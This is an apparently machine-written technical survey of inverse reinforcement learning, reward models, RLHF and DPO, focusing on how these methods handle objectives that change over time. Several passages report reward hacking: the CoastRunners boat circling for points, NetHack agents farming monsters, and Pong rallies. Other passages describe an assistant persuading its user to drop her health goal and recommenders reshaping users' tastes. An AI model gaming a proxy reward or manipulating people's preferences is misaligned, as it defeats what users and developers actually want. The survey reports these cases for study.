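# Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models when objectives change over time

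## Why machines learn objectives, and what it means for an objective to change

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants from how it behaves. Reward modelling is closely related but starts from people's judgements, for instance that one answer to a question is better than another. Both produce a reward function, a rule that represents an objective for a computer by giving each situation and action a number. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses of IRL that include predicting taxi routes and training a helicopter to perform difficult manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights. Reward models are most familiar from chatbots, where developers use them to turn a program that merely continues text into one whose answers people like.

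Most work on both techniques treats the objective as fixed. But people's objectives change over a lifetime, and sometimes within an afternoon, and much of the difficulty is in saying exactly what has changed.

### The trouble with writing an objective down

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. The obvious way to supply that reward is to write it by hand. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI (2016), describes how this can go wrong. The researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose aim, as most people understand it, is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress round the course. The researchers used these points as the reward, on the assumption that a high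 score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The training had worked, but the score was a poor stand-in for the race, and stand-ins are hard to avoid. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the story alongside a later one from NetHack, a dungeon game so difficult that programs almost never win it. Programs rewarded only for winning would therefore learn nothing, so researchers commonly reward the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there indefinitely. Dharna and colleagues argue that such failures persist with today's large models, despite the common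 sense in their training data.

Clark and Amodei suggested two remedies, letting the program learn from people playing the game or letting people evaluate how it plays. In both cases, the evidence about the objective comes from people, and nobody has to state it explicitly.

### States, rewards and imperfect choosers

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. Arora and Doshi illustrate it with a car joining a busy motorway. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions and speeds of the cars. An *action* is something the driver can do, such as braking. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action, and the *reward* is the number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. A designer might award +1 for an action that brings the merging car closer to the speed of the traffic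 near the junction, and −1 for one that widens the difference. Arora and Doshi point out that this rule omits the need to keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, so the reward would need further tuning.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state: brake nine times out of ten when the gap is short, say. To compare policies one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and the *discount factor*, γ, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 7.29 today. The value of a course of action is the expected sum

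r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

The same vocabulary applies to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition as appending that token to the text. With γ = 1, a correct answer is equally good whether it takes 300 tokens or 300,000, while a smaller γ favors the shorter answer. A conversation doesn't come with a reward like a game score or finishing line, so developers have to build one from data.

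Inferring a reward from people's choices also requires some account of how people choose, since nobody picks the best option every time. The usual account is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. In symbols,

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, and the sum runs over every available action a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If she has two routes home, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, she picks at random when β = 0, takes the better route 73 per cent of the time when β = 1, and takes it more than 99 per cent of the time when β = 5.

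The formula is convenient, but it is a strong claim about people. It implies that they make worse mistakes less often and have no consistent bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for alternatives, including models in which people maximise a value disturbed by random noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, these models give the same formula.

### Behaviour and judgements

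Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, illustrate the two kinds of evidence with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. Evidence from behaviour is a good answer written by a competent person, which tells the student to apologise, give a reason and promise a new date. Evidence from judgement pairs that answer with a worse one, which tells the student to just say they were busy, and records which of the two a person preferred.

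Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons and demonstrations as choices from different sets of options. Someone comparing two replies chooses between those two, while someone demonstrating a task implicitly chooses from everything she could have done. A demonstration can therefore rule out many more reward functions than a comparison, but only if the learner has correctly guessed what the options were. For example, a driver who takes the coast road reveals a liking for scenery if the motorway was open, but not if it was closed.

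When the menu has just two items, A and B, and β is 1, the Boltzmann formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, on which most reward models rest:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, either option is equally likely to be preferred, and as the difference grows, the preference gets closer to certain.

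An IRL method takes a record of states and actions, usually with knowledge of how the environment responds, and returns a reward function that best explains the behaviour. Reward modelling takes labelled comparisons and returns a function that scores new outputs, including ones nobody has compared. Engineers then run reinforcement learning on the reward to get a policy. Plain imitation would be quicker because it copies the policy directly, but Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that a reward function transfers better to new situations. A driver's dislike of tailgating still applies in a new car with different brakes, where copying her old pedal movements would no longer work. This argument assumes that the environment changes but the objective does not.

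### The static-preference assumption

The same assumption is built into the mathematics. To fit a reward model, developers search for the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means maximising the average of log P(A preferred to B) over the whole dataset. This r does not depend on time, so a comparison from last year and one from this morning count equally as evidence about it. IRL usually pools its demonstrations in the same way.

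The *static-preference assumption* is that a single reward function generated all the data and will still hold when the system is in use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find this assumption throughout current methods for aligning AI with what people want.

The two parts can fail separately. Suppose a man prefers salad to a burger in nine comparisons out of ten in January, and in one out of ten in June. If the dataset holds equal numbers of comparisons from both months, he chooses salad half the time overall, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the two meals equal reward, even though he had a strong preference in each month. If all the data come from January, the model gives salad a reward about 2.2 units higher than the burger, which is right for January but predicts the wrong preferred meal in June. Collecting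 more comparisons in the same proportions would not fix either error.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people's judgements change by repeatedly asking them which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same case around 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

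Those percentages alone do not show that anybody's objective had changed. A Boltzmann-rational person with a constant reward function can favour one patient and still choose the other in 10 per cent of trials. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This is stronger evidence of change, because constant random error would not produce that pattern, although growing boredom might.

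*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that over years, rather than two weeks, values also shift with culture, new generations and sudden changes in circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cautions that preferences differ by context and time horizon, so a system fitted to one moment may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

### Four changes that share a name

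The phrase "changing objective" covers several different events, and they call for different responses.

Tastes can drift slowly. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with people who score a program's behaviour while it is learning, and whose standards shift during the session. The method compares scores only within windows of ten consecutive pieces of behaviour, about five seconds of guidance, because a person's standard should stay roughly constant for that long. This works because the most recent evidence is nearly correct when drift is slow.

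Recent behavior is a worse guide when a person switches among a few stable goals. A woman who drives fast to work on weekdays and takes the scenic road on Sundays has two objectives, and last Sunday's drive predicts this Sunday's better than Friday's commute does. A switch can also come without warning. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) analyzes this case, assuming that feedback after a mistake reveals the right action. It proves that a system that never uses feedback on what it has just done can make errors in proportion to the length of the interaction, while one that corrects itself after the first error following each switch makes errors only in proportion to the number of switches.

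Sometimes a person's goal stays fixed while their beliefs about how to reach it change. A man who wants to lower his cholesterol gives up eggs, then reads newer advice and starts eating them again. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to call this a change of reward function, but they also note that ordinary reward learning does not separate beliefs from preferences, so the learned function will change anyway. A learned objective that includes "eggs are bad" treats avoiding eggs as an end, when it was only a means of lowering cholesterol. The CoastRunners score had the same flaw, since it rewarded hitting targets that should only have marked the way round the course. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also discusses this boat race.

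Finally, the system itself may cause the objective to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe how this happens in a loop in recommender systems. The software infers tastes from people's clicks, its recommendations alter what they click next, and these new habits form new tastes. The data then partly reflect the software's effects, and training can favour whatever makes people easier to satisfy.

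These cases overlap. Drift and switching describe how a change unfolds, whereas influence by the system describes its cause. A recommender, for example, could change people's tastes gradually or suddenly, or change only their beliefs. As a technical term, *preference drift* means any change, gradual or sudden, in the reward function that generates behaviour or feedback. It does not include a new belief about how to achieve the same end.

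An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how hard it may be to tell from the data which kind of change has taken place. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

Her worry about her health may have faded over the months. She may want one thing in the morning and another late at night, every day. Her doctor may have told her that the diet makes no difference to her condition. Or the assistant may have persuaded her, perhaps because its training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her concerns raised satisfaction more than nagging her about vegetables. The log could contain the same two requests in all four cases. A method that assumes static preferences would treat them as two noisy readings of one objective and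 infer something in between.

There is a case for following either request. Alice made the first for exactly this moment, and an assistant that drops it as soon as she asks hasn't helped her. Franklin and colleagues would call it a meta-preference, a preference about which of her preferences should take priority. They also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in their more emotional moments. The second request comes from Alice as she is now. It is her dinner, and she may have learned something since she made the first request.

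Carroll and colleagues prove that a problem with a changing reward can always be rewritten as one with a fixed reward, but this does not settle which of Alice's judgments should count. If the state includes her frame of mind, for example, one fixed function can score fast food low when she is anxious about her health and high when she is not. Other problems may require putting the whole history into the state. The proof starts from a rule for scoring complete histories, however, and whoever writes that rule must already have decided whether to score the burger as the earlier Alice would, as the present one does, or as some mixture of the two.

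## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a fixed reward from behaviour

For a fixed objective, Arora and Doshi set up IRL by taking an MDP, removing its reward function and adding a set of *trajectories*, which are records of an agent's states and actions. Researchers call the observed agent the expert, even if it performs poorly. In the classical version, the learner knows everything about the MDP except the reward.

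The learner wants the reward that best explains the trajectories, but "best explains" needs a definition, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. The learned reward is also hard to evaluate. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a learned reward may differ greatly from the true one and still produce identical behaviour. Counting the states where two policies agree can also mislead, because the only state where they differ may be the one just before a collision. Arora and Doshi therefore recommend comparing how much value the expert's policy and the learned policy earn under the true reward. Researchers can do this only in tests where they know that reward.

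### A reward that makes the expert optimal

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first machine learning algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the expert always acts optimally and looked for the rewards that would make this true.

Picture a cat with two places to lie, a sunny windowsill and a cold floor. Every minute it can stay or move. On the sill it stays, and from the floor it always moves to the sill. Wherever the cat is now, it will be on the sill a minute later, so

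V(sill) = r(sill) + γ·V(sill)
V(floor) = r(floor) + γ·V(sill)

The cat's policy is optimal if V(sill) is at least V(floor). Subtracting one line from the other reduces this to r(sill) ≥ r(floor). Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write out the same condition for any number of states:

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every alternative action a

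Here r lists the reward of each state, P* holds the transition probabilities under the expert's actions, Pₐ those under the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix turns rewards into long-run values, and the first bracket compares where the two actions lead.

These conditions are linear in r, so standard software can search through the rewards that satisfy them. Many do, including any constant. Ng and Russell therefore added preferences of their own. The best reward is the one under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the largest total margin, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favours leaving most states at zero. For the cat, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight c, the program maximises

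2(r(sill) − r(floor)) − c(|r(sill)| + |r(floor)|)

If c is below 2, the inferred reward is 1 for the sill and −1 for the floor. If c is above 2, the penalty makes both rewards zero. The cat's behaviour gives no reason to prefer 1 and −1 over, say, 1 and 0.

The assumption that behaviour is optimal causes more trouble. If the cat occasionally moves from the sill to the floor, then staying and moving must both be optimal, so the two rewards must be equal. The method then infers that a cat that spends nearly all day in the sun is indifferent to it. Zhu and colleagues warn that strongly inconsistent demonstrations are likely to produce a reward of zero everywhere.

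### Matching what the expert does on average

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) dropped the requirement that the expert be optimal and the promise to recover the reward. They aimed instead to perform as well as the expert.

"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = θ·φ(s). For a driver, the features φ might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and the weights θ determine how much each feature matters. A policy's *feature expectations*, μ, are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy, and the policy's value is θ·μ. A learner whose feature expectations equal the expert's therefore achieves the same value as the expert, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are within a distance ε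 of each other, their values differ by at most ε, provided the absolute sizes of the weights sum to no more than 1.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats these two steps until no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The designer can pick one of the policies found, or mix several by choosing one at random at the start of each run.

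Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds and demonstrations required depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Their bound on demonstrations is loose. For ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound shows that about 1.2 million trajectories are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough.

Many different behaviours can also have the same averages. For example, a commuter might drive five of her ten miles on the motorway every day. A learner that flips a coin each morning to choose between driving all ten miles on the motorway and driving none would match her average but never take her route.

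### A probability for every reward

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the rewards that fit and gave each a probability. They assumed a Boltzmann-rational expert, so a lapse by the cat makes some rewards less likely without ruling them out. The probability of a reward function R after seeing the data is

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ [exp(β·Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σₐ exp(β·Q*(sᵢ, a))]

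P(R) is the *prior*, the probability of R before any data, and Q* is the action value from the Boltzmann formula, computed under R. Multiplying over all the observations is valid only if the expert's policy never changes. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly state this condition, which is a form of the static-preference assumption.

The prior makes the modeller's preferences explicit. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are close to zero. They recommend using the average over all rewards instead, because the probability distribution often has several peaks and the highest may be unrepresentative. They also proved that the best policy for the average reward minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward.

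Their program needs a lot of computation because it moves randomly through the space of possible rewards and must update its plan whenever the optimal policy changes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that Bayesian IRL had so far worked only in fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simplified the calculation at each step and extended this kind of sampling to continuous spaces.

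### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the Boltzmann choice formula. Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to work. A left turn at the first junction leads to one of them, and a right turn leads to a second junction where the other two divide. Q* is the same for both turns, so a Boltzmann-rational driver turns left half the time. The three routes then have probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent because of where the roads fork, even though the driver values them equally.

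Their alternative gives probabilities to whole paths. Many distributions over paths match the expert's average features, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds no preference that the averages don't require. When every action has a certain outcome, this distribution is

P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path)

The three equal routes now each get a probability of one third, as do the commuter's routes if they have zero, five and ten motorway miles. This is less lopsided than the coin flip, but it still does not reflect that she always takes the middle route, which only an extra feature could capture.

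Listing every path is hopeless in any large problem, so the calculation works backwards from the end, using what Gleave and Toyer call a softened version of the Bellman equations, the standard equations of planning:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]
V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))
π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first line adds the current reward to the expected value of the next state, s′. The second line takes the log of summed exponentials, a *soft maximum*, where ordinary planning would take the value of the best action. The soft maximum is never below that value and rises when several actions are good. The third line gives the policy. If each of the three routes has a reward of 0 and γ is 1, the second junction has value log 2, or 0.69, because two routes start there. The driver therefore turns right with probability 2/3 and then picks each of those two routes with probability 1/2, so all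 three routes have probability 1/3.

To fit the reward, the program maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The log-probability of each action is Q − V. Each Q includes the value of the next state, and the following step subtracts that value again, so with enough data nearly everything cancels:

log-likelihood = average discounted reward of the demonstrations − V(s₀) + constant

V(s₀), the soft value of the starting state, depends on everything the expert could have done. A good reward function therefore gives the demonstrated behaviour a high score without also raising the score of everything else. A reward of zero everywhere is no longer a good fit, because it implies that the expert acts at random.

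The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights θ, is simple:

gradient = expert's feature counts − model's feature counts

If the expert drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The whole training loop is:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work backwards through the soft equations to get a policy.
3. Run that policy forwards to find how often it visits each state, and so its feature counts.
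4. Move the weights a small step along the gradient, and return to step 2 until the counts match.

A neural network can replace the weighted sum of features. Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from entropy no longer applies in that case, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 version on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over twelve weeks. They modelled a road network of over 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

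| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Q* choice formula, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Q* choice formula, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The improvement was statistically significant but small, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route already worked fairly well. The model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers at every hour of the day, so the experiment could not show whether a driver's preferences changed with the time of day.

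### One frequency, several rewards

The simplest case shows how much the inferred reward depends on the assumptions. Suppose an agent faces a one-step choice between A and B and picks A 73 per cent of the time. The only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, so θ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. At θ = 0 the model assigns A a probability of 0.50, so the gradient is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. A step of size 1 raises θ to 0.23 and the probability of A to 0.56. The next step raises θ to 0.40, and the updates converge to log(0.73/0.27), which is very close to 1.

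This calculation sets β to 1, so the *temperature*, 1/β, is also 1. At temperature 2, the same 73 per cent implies a reward gap of 2, because a more erratic agent needs a stronger preference to choose A as often. The frequency therefore determines only the gap divided by the temperature. It also doesn't determine the absolute level of the rewards, since rewards of 11 and 10 fit as well as 1 and 0. A later section explains in full what such data cannot determine.

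The inferred reward depends just as much on the transition probabilities. Suppose A leads to a prize half the time and to nothing otherwise, while B always leads to nothing. At temperature 1 the expected reward of A must be 1, so the prize is worth 2. A learner who wrongly thinks that A always succeeds will infer that the prize is worth 1. The agent may also be wrong about the probabilities. If she overestimates her chances, a learner who uses the true odds will conclude that she wants the prize more than she does.

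The calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are random. If the agent picks A 73 per cent of the time only because A comes first on the list, the fit still returns a reward gap of 1.

### When the outcome is partly luck

The 2008 path formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. For cases where outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, assuming that chance has a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how this fails with an example, given here with slightly altered numbers. A safe road has a reward of 1. A shortcut has a reward of 4 half the time and −100 the other half, so its average is −48.

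The safe path has weight e¹, or 2.7. The lucky shortcut has weight ½·e⁴, or 27.3, and the unlucky one has almost none. The formula therefore predicts a 91 per cent chance that the driver will take the shortcut and be lucky, which is impossible when the odds are even. In effect, it treats luck as something the driver can choose, with only a small penalty. A learner that used it to interpret a sensible driver, who stays on the safe road, would underestimate how much she cares about the prize.

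Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) corrected this in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness in the agent's own actions, given what she knows when she acts, and not the randomness of the world. The soft equations therefore contain E[V(s′)], which averages over possible outcomes before the actions are compared. The safe road scores 1 and the shortcut scores −48, so the driver stays on the safe road.

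### Learning without a table of transitions

Each pass through the training loop solves a planning problem, which requires a table of transition probabilities. Nobody has such a table for a robot arm. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) avoids needing one by training two functions against each other. The first is a policy, π, which acts in the environment or a simulator. The second, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert and not from the policy:

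D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Training adjusts f so that D better separates the two sources, and gives the policy a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The policy therefore receives f plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, the same trade-off as in maximum-entropy IRL.

At the ideal end point, the policy copies the expert, D is one half everywhere, and f equals the logarithm of the expert's probabilities. For the agent who picks A 73 per cent of the time, f is −0.31 for A and −1.31 for B, so the gap is again 1.

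In longer tasks f equals Q − V, which mixes the reward with later consequences that depend on the environment. A robot with a different motor would need the reward alone. The method therefore splits f into g(s), which is meant to be the reward, and γ·h(s′) − h(s), which absorbs the rest. Gleave and Toyer prove that g matches the true reward up to a constant, but only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, training reaches the best possible solution and the states are suitably connected.

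The last condition fails on a chessboard where every move goes to an adjacent square. White always leads to black and black to white, so the data cannot determine how much the white squares are worth relative to the black ones. Adding an option to stay put solves the problem. Gleave and Toyer could not tell whether the standard robotics and Atari benchmarks meet the condition.

Gleave and Toyer also explain why good benchmark results may be weak evidence about the quality of the learned reward. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an attempt ends when the robot falls over. A constant reward for every step before the fall is enough to produce behaviour that seems competent, even without any information from an expert. Some network designs force the learned reward to be positive until the attempt ends, so a program can appear to have solved the task whatever it has learned. They recommend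 comparing algorithms on attempts of fixed length.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Many later methods search for a good reward step by step, and can reach different answers from different starting points. Zhu and colleagues returned to Ng and Russell's formulation in 2025 because it is *convex*, which means that a solution is the best overall if no small change can improve it. They argue that this matters in neuroscience and psychology, where researchers may design further experiments around the inferred reward. On a 16-by-16 grid where moves went astray 10 per cent of the time, they recovered a reward with a similarity of 0.85 to the true one, on a scale where a random reward would score around 0. The resulting policy agreed with the expert's in 94 per cent of squares, and the calculation took 1.65 seconds. However, the method was given the expert's complete optimal policy, which no real dataset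 would contain. For an expert with conflicting subgoals, Zhu and colleagues cut the record into stretches and fitted a reward to each. This is close to the problem of changing rewards, but in their example the program was given the points at which to cut.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) allows the reward for an action in a given state to vary randomly. Methods that match expected reward cannot distinguish a job that pays 5 from one that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, because both pay 5 on average. Bayesian IRL doesn't capture this difference either, because its probabilities describe the learner's uncertainty about a reward that is itself a single number. Wu and colleagues learn a probability distribution for each reward. They require that the expert's total reward be at least as likely as the learner's to exceed any given threshold, and they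 penalise the learned reward for each violation.

One motive for modelling reward as a distribution comes from animal behaviour, where dopamine, a brain chemical that acts as a reward signal, varies from trial to trial. Wu and colleagues report that their method succeeds on artificial problems, neurobehavioural recordings and simulated robots without further interaction with the environment. The researcher must choose a measure of risk in advance, so the fit carries an assumption about the expert's attitude to risk as well as her rewards. Wu and colleagues usually choose a measure based only on the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. The distributions are also fixed, so they can describe a reward that varies at random from trial to trial but not one that drifts over months.

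The expert may also be one of many interacting agents. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the causal-entropy principle to *mean-field games*, models of very large populations in which each agent responds to the group's overall behaviour. It matches the expert's long-run averages per step rather than discounted totals, which suits behaviour with no natural end and removes the need to choose a discount factor.

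Wu and colleagues list fine-tuning large language models among the current uses of IRL. In Sun and van der Schaar's formulation, each action appends a token to the text, so the transitions are certain and fully known. The 2008 formula therefore holds without the correction for chance, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Nobody can compute the soft value of a prompt by working backwards from every ending, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion continuations of just two tokens. A program can instead estimate the gradient from samples. It raises the reward of answers that people wrote and lowers the reward of answers that the model wrote, until the average rewards of the two are about equal.

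## How reward models are trained from comparisons and then optimised

Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, reward modelling doesn't need a person who can perform the task, only one who can recognise when it has gone better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that human comparisons were enough to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Earlier researchers had also trained systems from comparisons, but on much simpler problems.

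Their system ran three processes in parallel. The first trained a policy in a simulator to increase its predicted reward. In the second, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The third trained a neural network to predict reward from all the judgements so far, and the policy then trained on the updated predictions.

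Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a program trained on the real reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons per game gave mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the program did better than one that learned from the game score with the same algorithm. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, by making 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour.

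People judged less than 1 per cent of what the programs did, but the timing of their judgements mattered. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. The policy had reached situations that nobody had judged, so the feedback was out of date even though the objective and people's preferences had not changed.

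### The loss

For a language model, each comparison consists of a prompt x, the preferred answer y₁ and the rejected answer y₂. Developers fit the reward function r by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

L(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices. Before averaging, a pair adds 0.13 to the total if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if they tie, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. The gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the last, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

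A careless click on an easy pair can therefore distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 per cent. A single careless click can then add at most 3.0 to the loss, however wide the gap.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Since the loss depends only on differences between rewards, developers often shift the rewards to average zero.

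### Optimising against the learned reward

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) puts these pieces together. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, developers first train a language model on good written answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to find the policy π that maximises

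average r(x, y) − η·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model, π_ref, is the language model as it was before this last stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers that the new policy writes. If the reference model gives some answer 1 per cent of the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. The weight η sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues call this weight β, but here β already stands for a person's reliability in the Boltzmann formula. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

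The best policy has an exact formula. Define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. For each prompt, the objective then equals η·log Z(x) − η·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and A's reward is 1 point higher. The best policy gives A 73 per cent of the time when η = 1, 88 per cent when η = 0.5, and almost always when η = 0.1.

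A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, but each reply takes n times as much computation to generate.

### Removing the separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the formula for π* in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

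r(x, y) = η·log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + η·log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the policy being trained for π* gives a loss with no reward model in it:

L(π) = −average of log σ(η·log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − η·log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)))

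Training raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones, and adjusts most where the policy's ordering is most wrong. The reward is still implicit in the policy. In the example with η = 1, a policy that moves from 50 to 73 per cent on answer A has a reward gap of log(0.73/0.50) − log(0.27/0.50), which is again about 1.

This replaces reinforcement learning with an ordinary fitting problem, so developers no longer have to generate new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as RLHF for controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. But DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people choose. It also gives every comparison equal weight regardless of its date, and a later section presents a version of the loss that corrects this.

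### How developers use and test reward models

Separate reward models remain useful despite DPO. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) lists other uses for them, including ranking candidate answers, filtering data and evaluating systems automatically. Developers can also audit a separate reward model independently of the policy.

The obvious test of a reward model is how often it matches comparisons it has not seen. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as reward models on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. None reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this shortfall comes from the labels, since annotators disagree and often have to choose between two flawed answers. But the labels can't explain all of it, because adding four simple measurements (length, toxicity, whether the answer is a refusal,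 and similarity to the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84.

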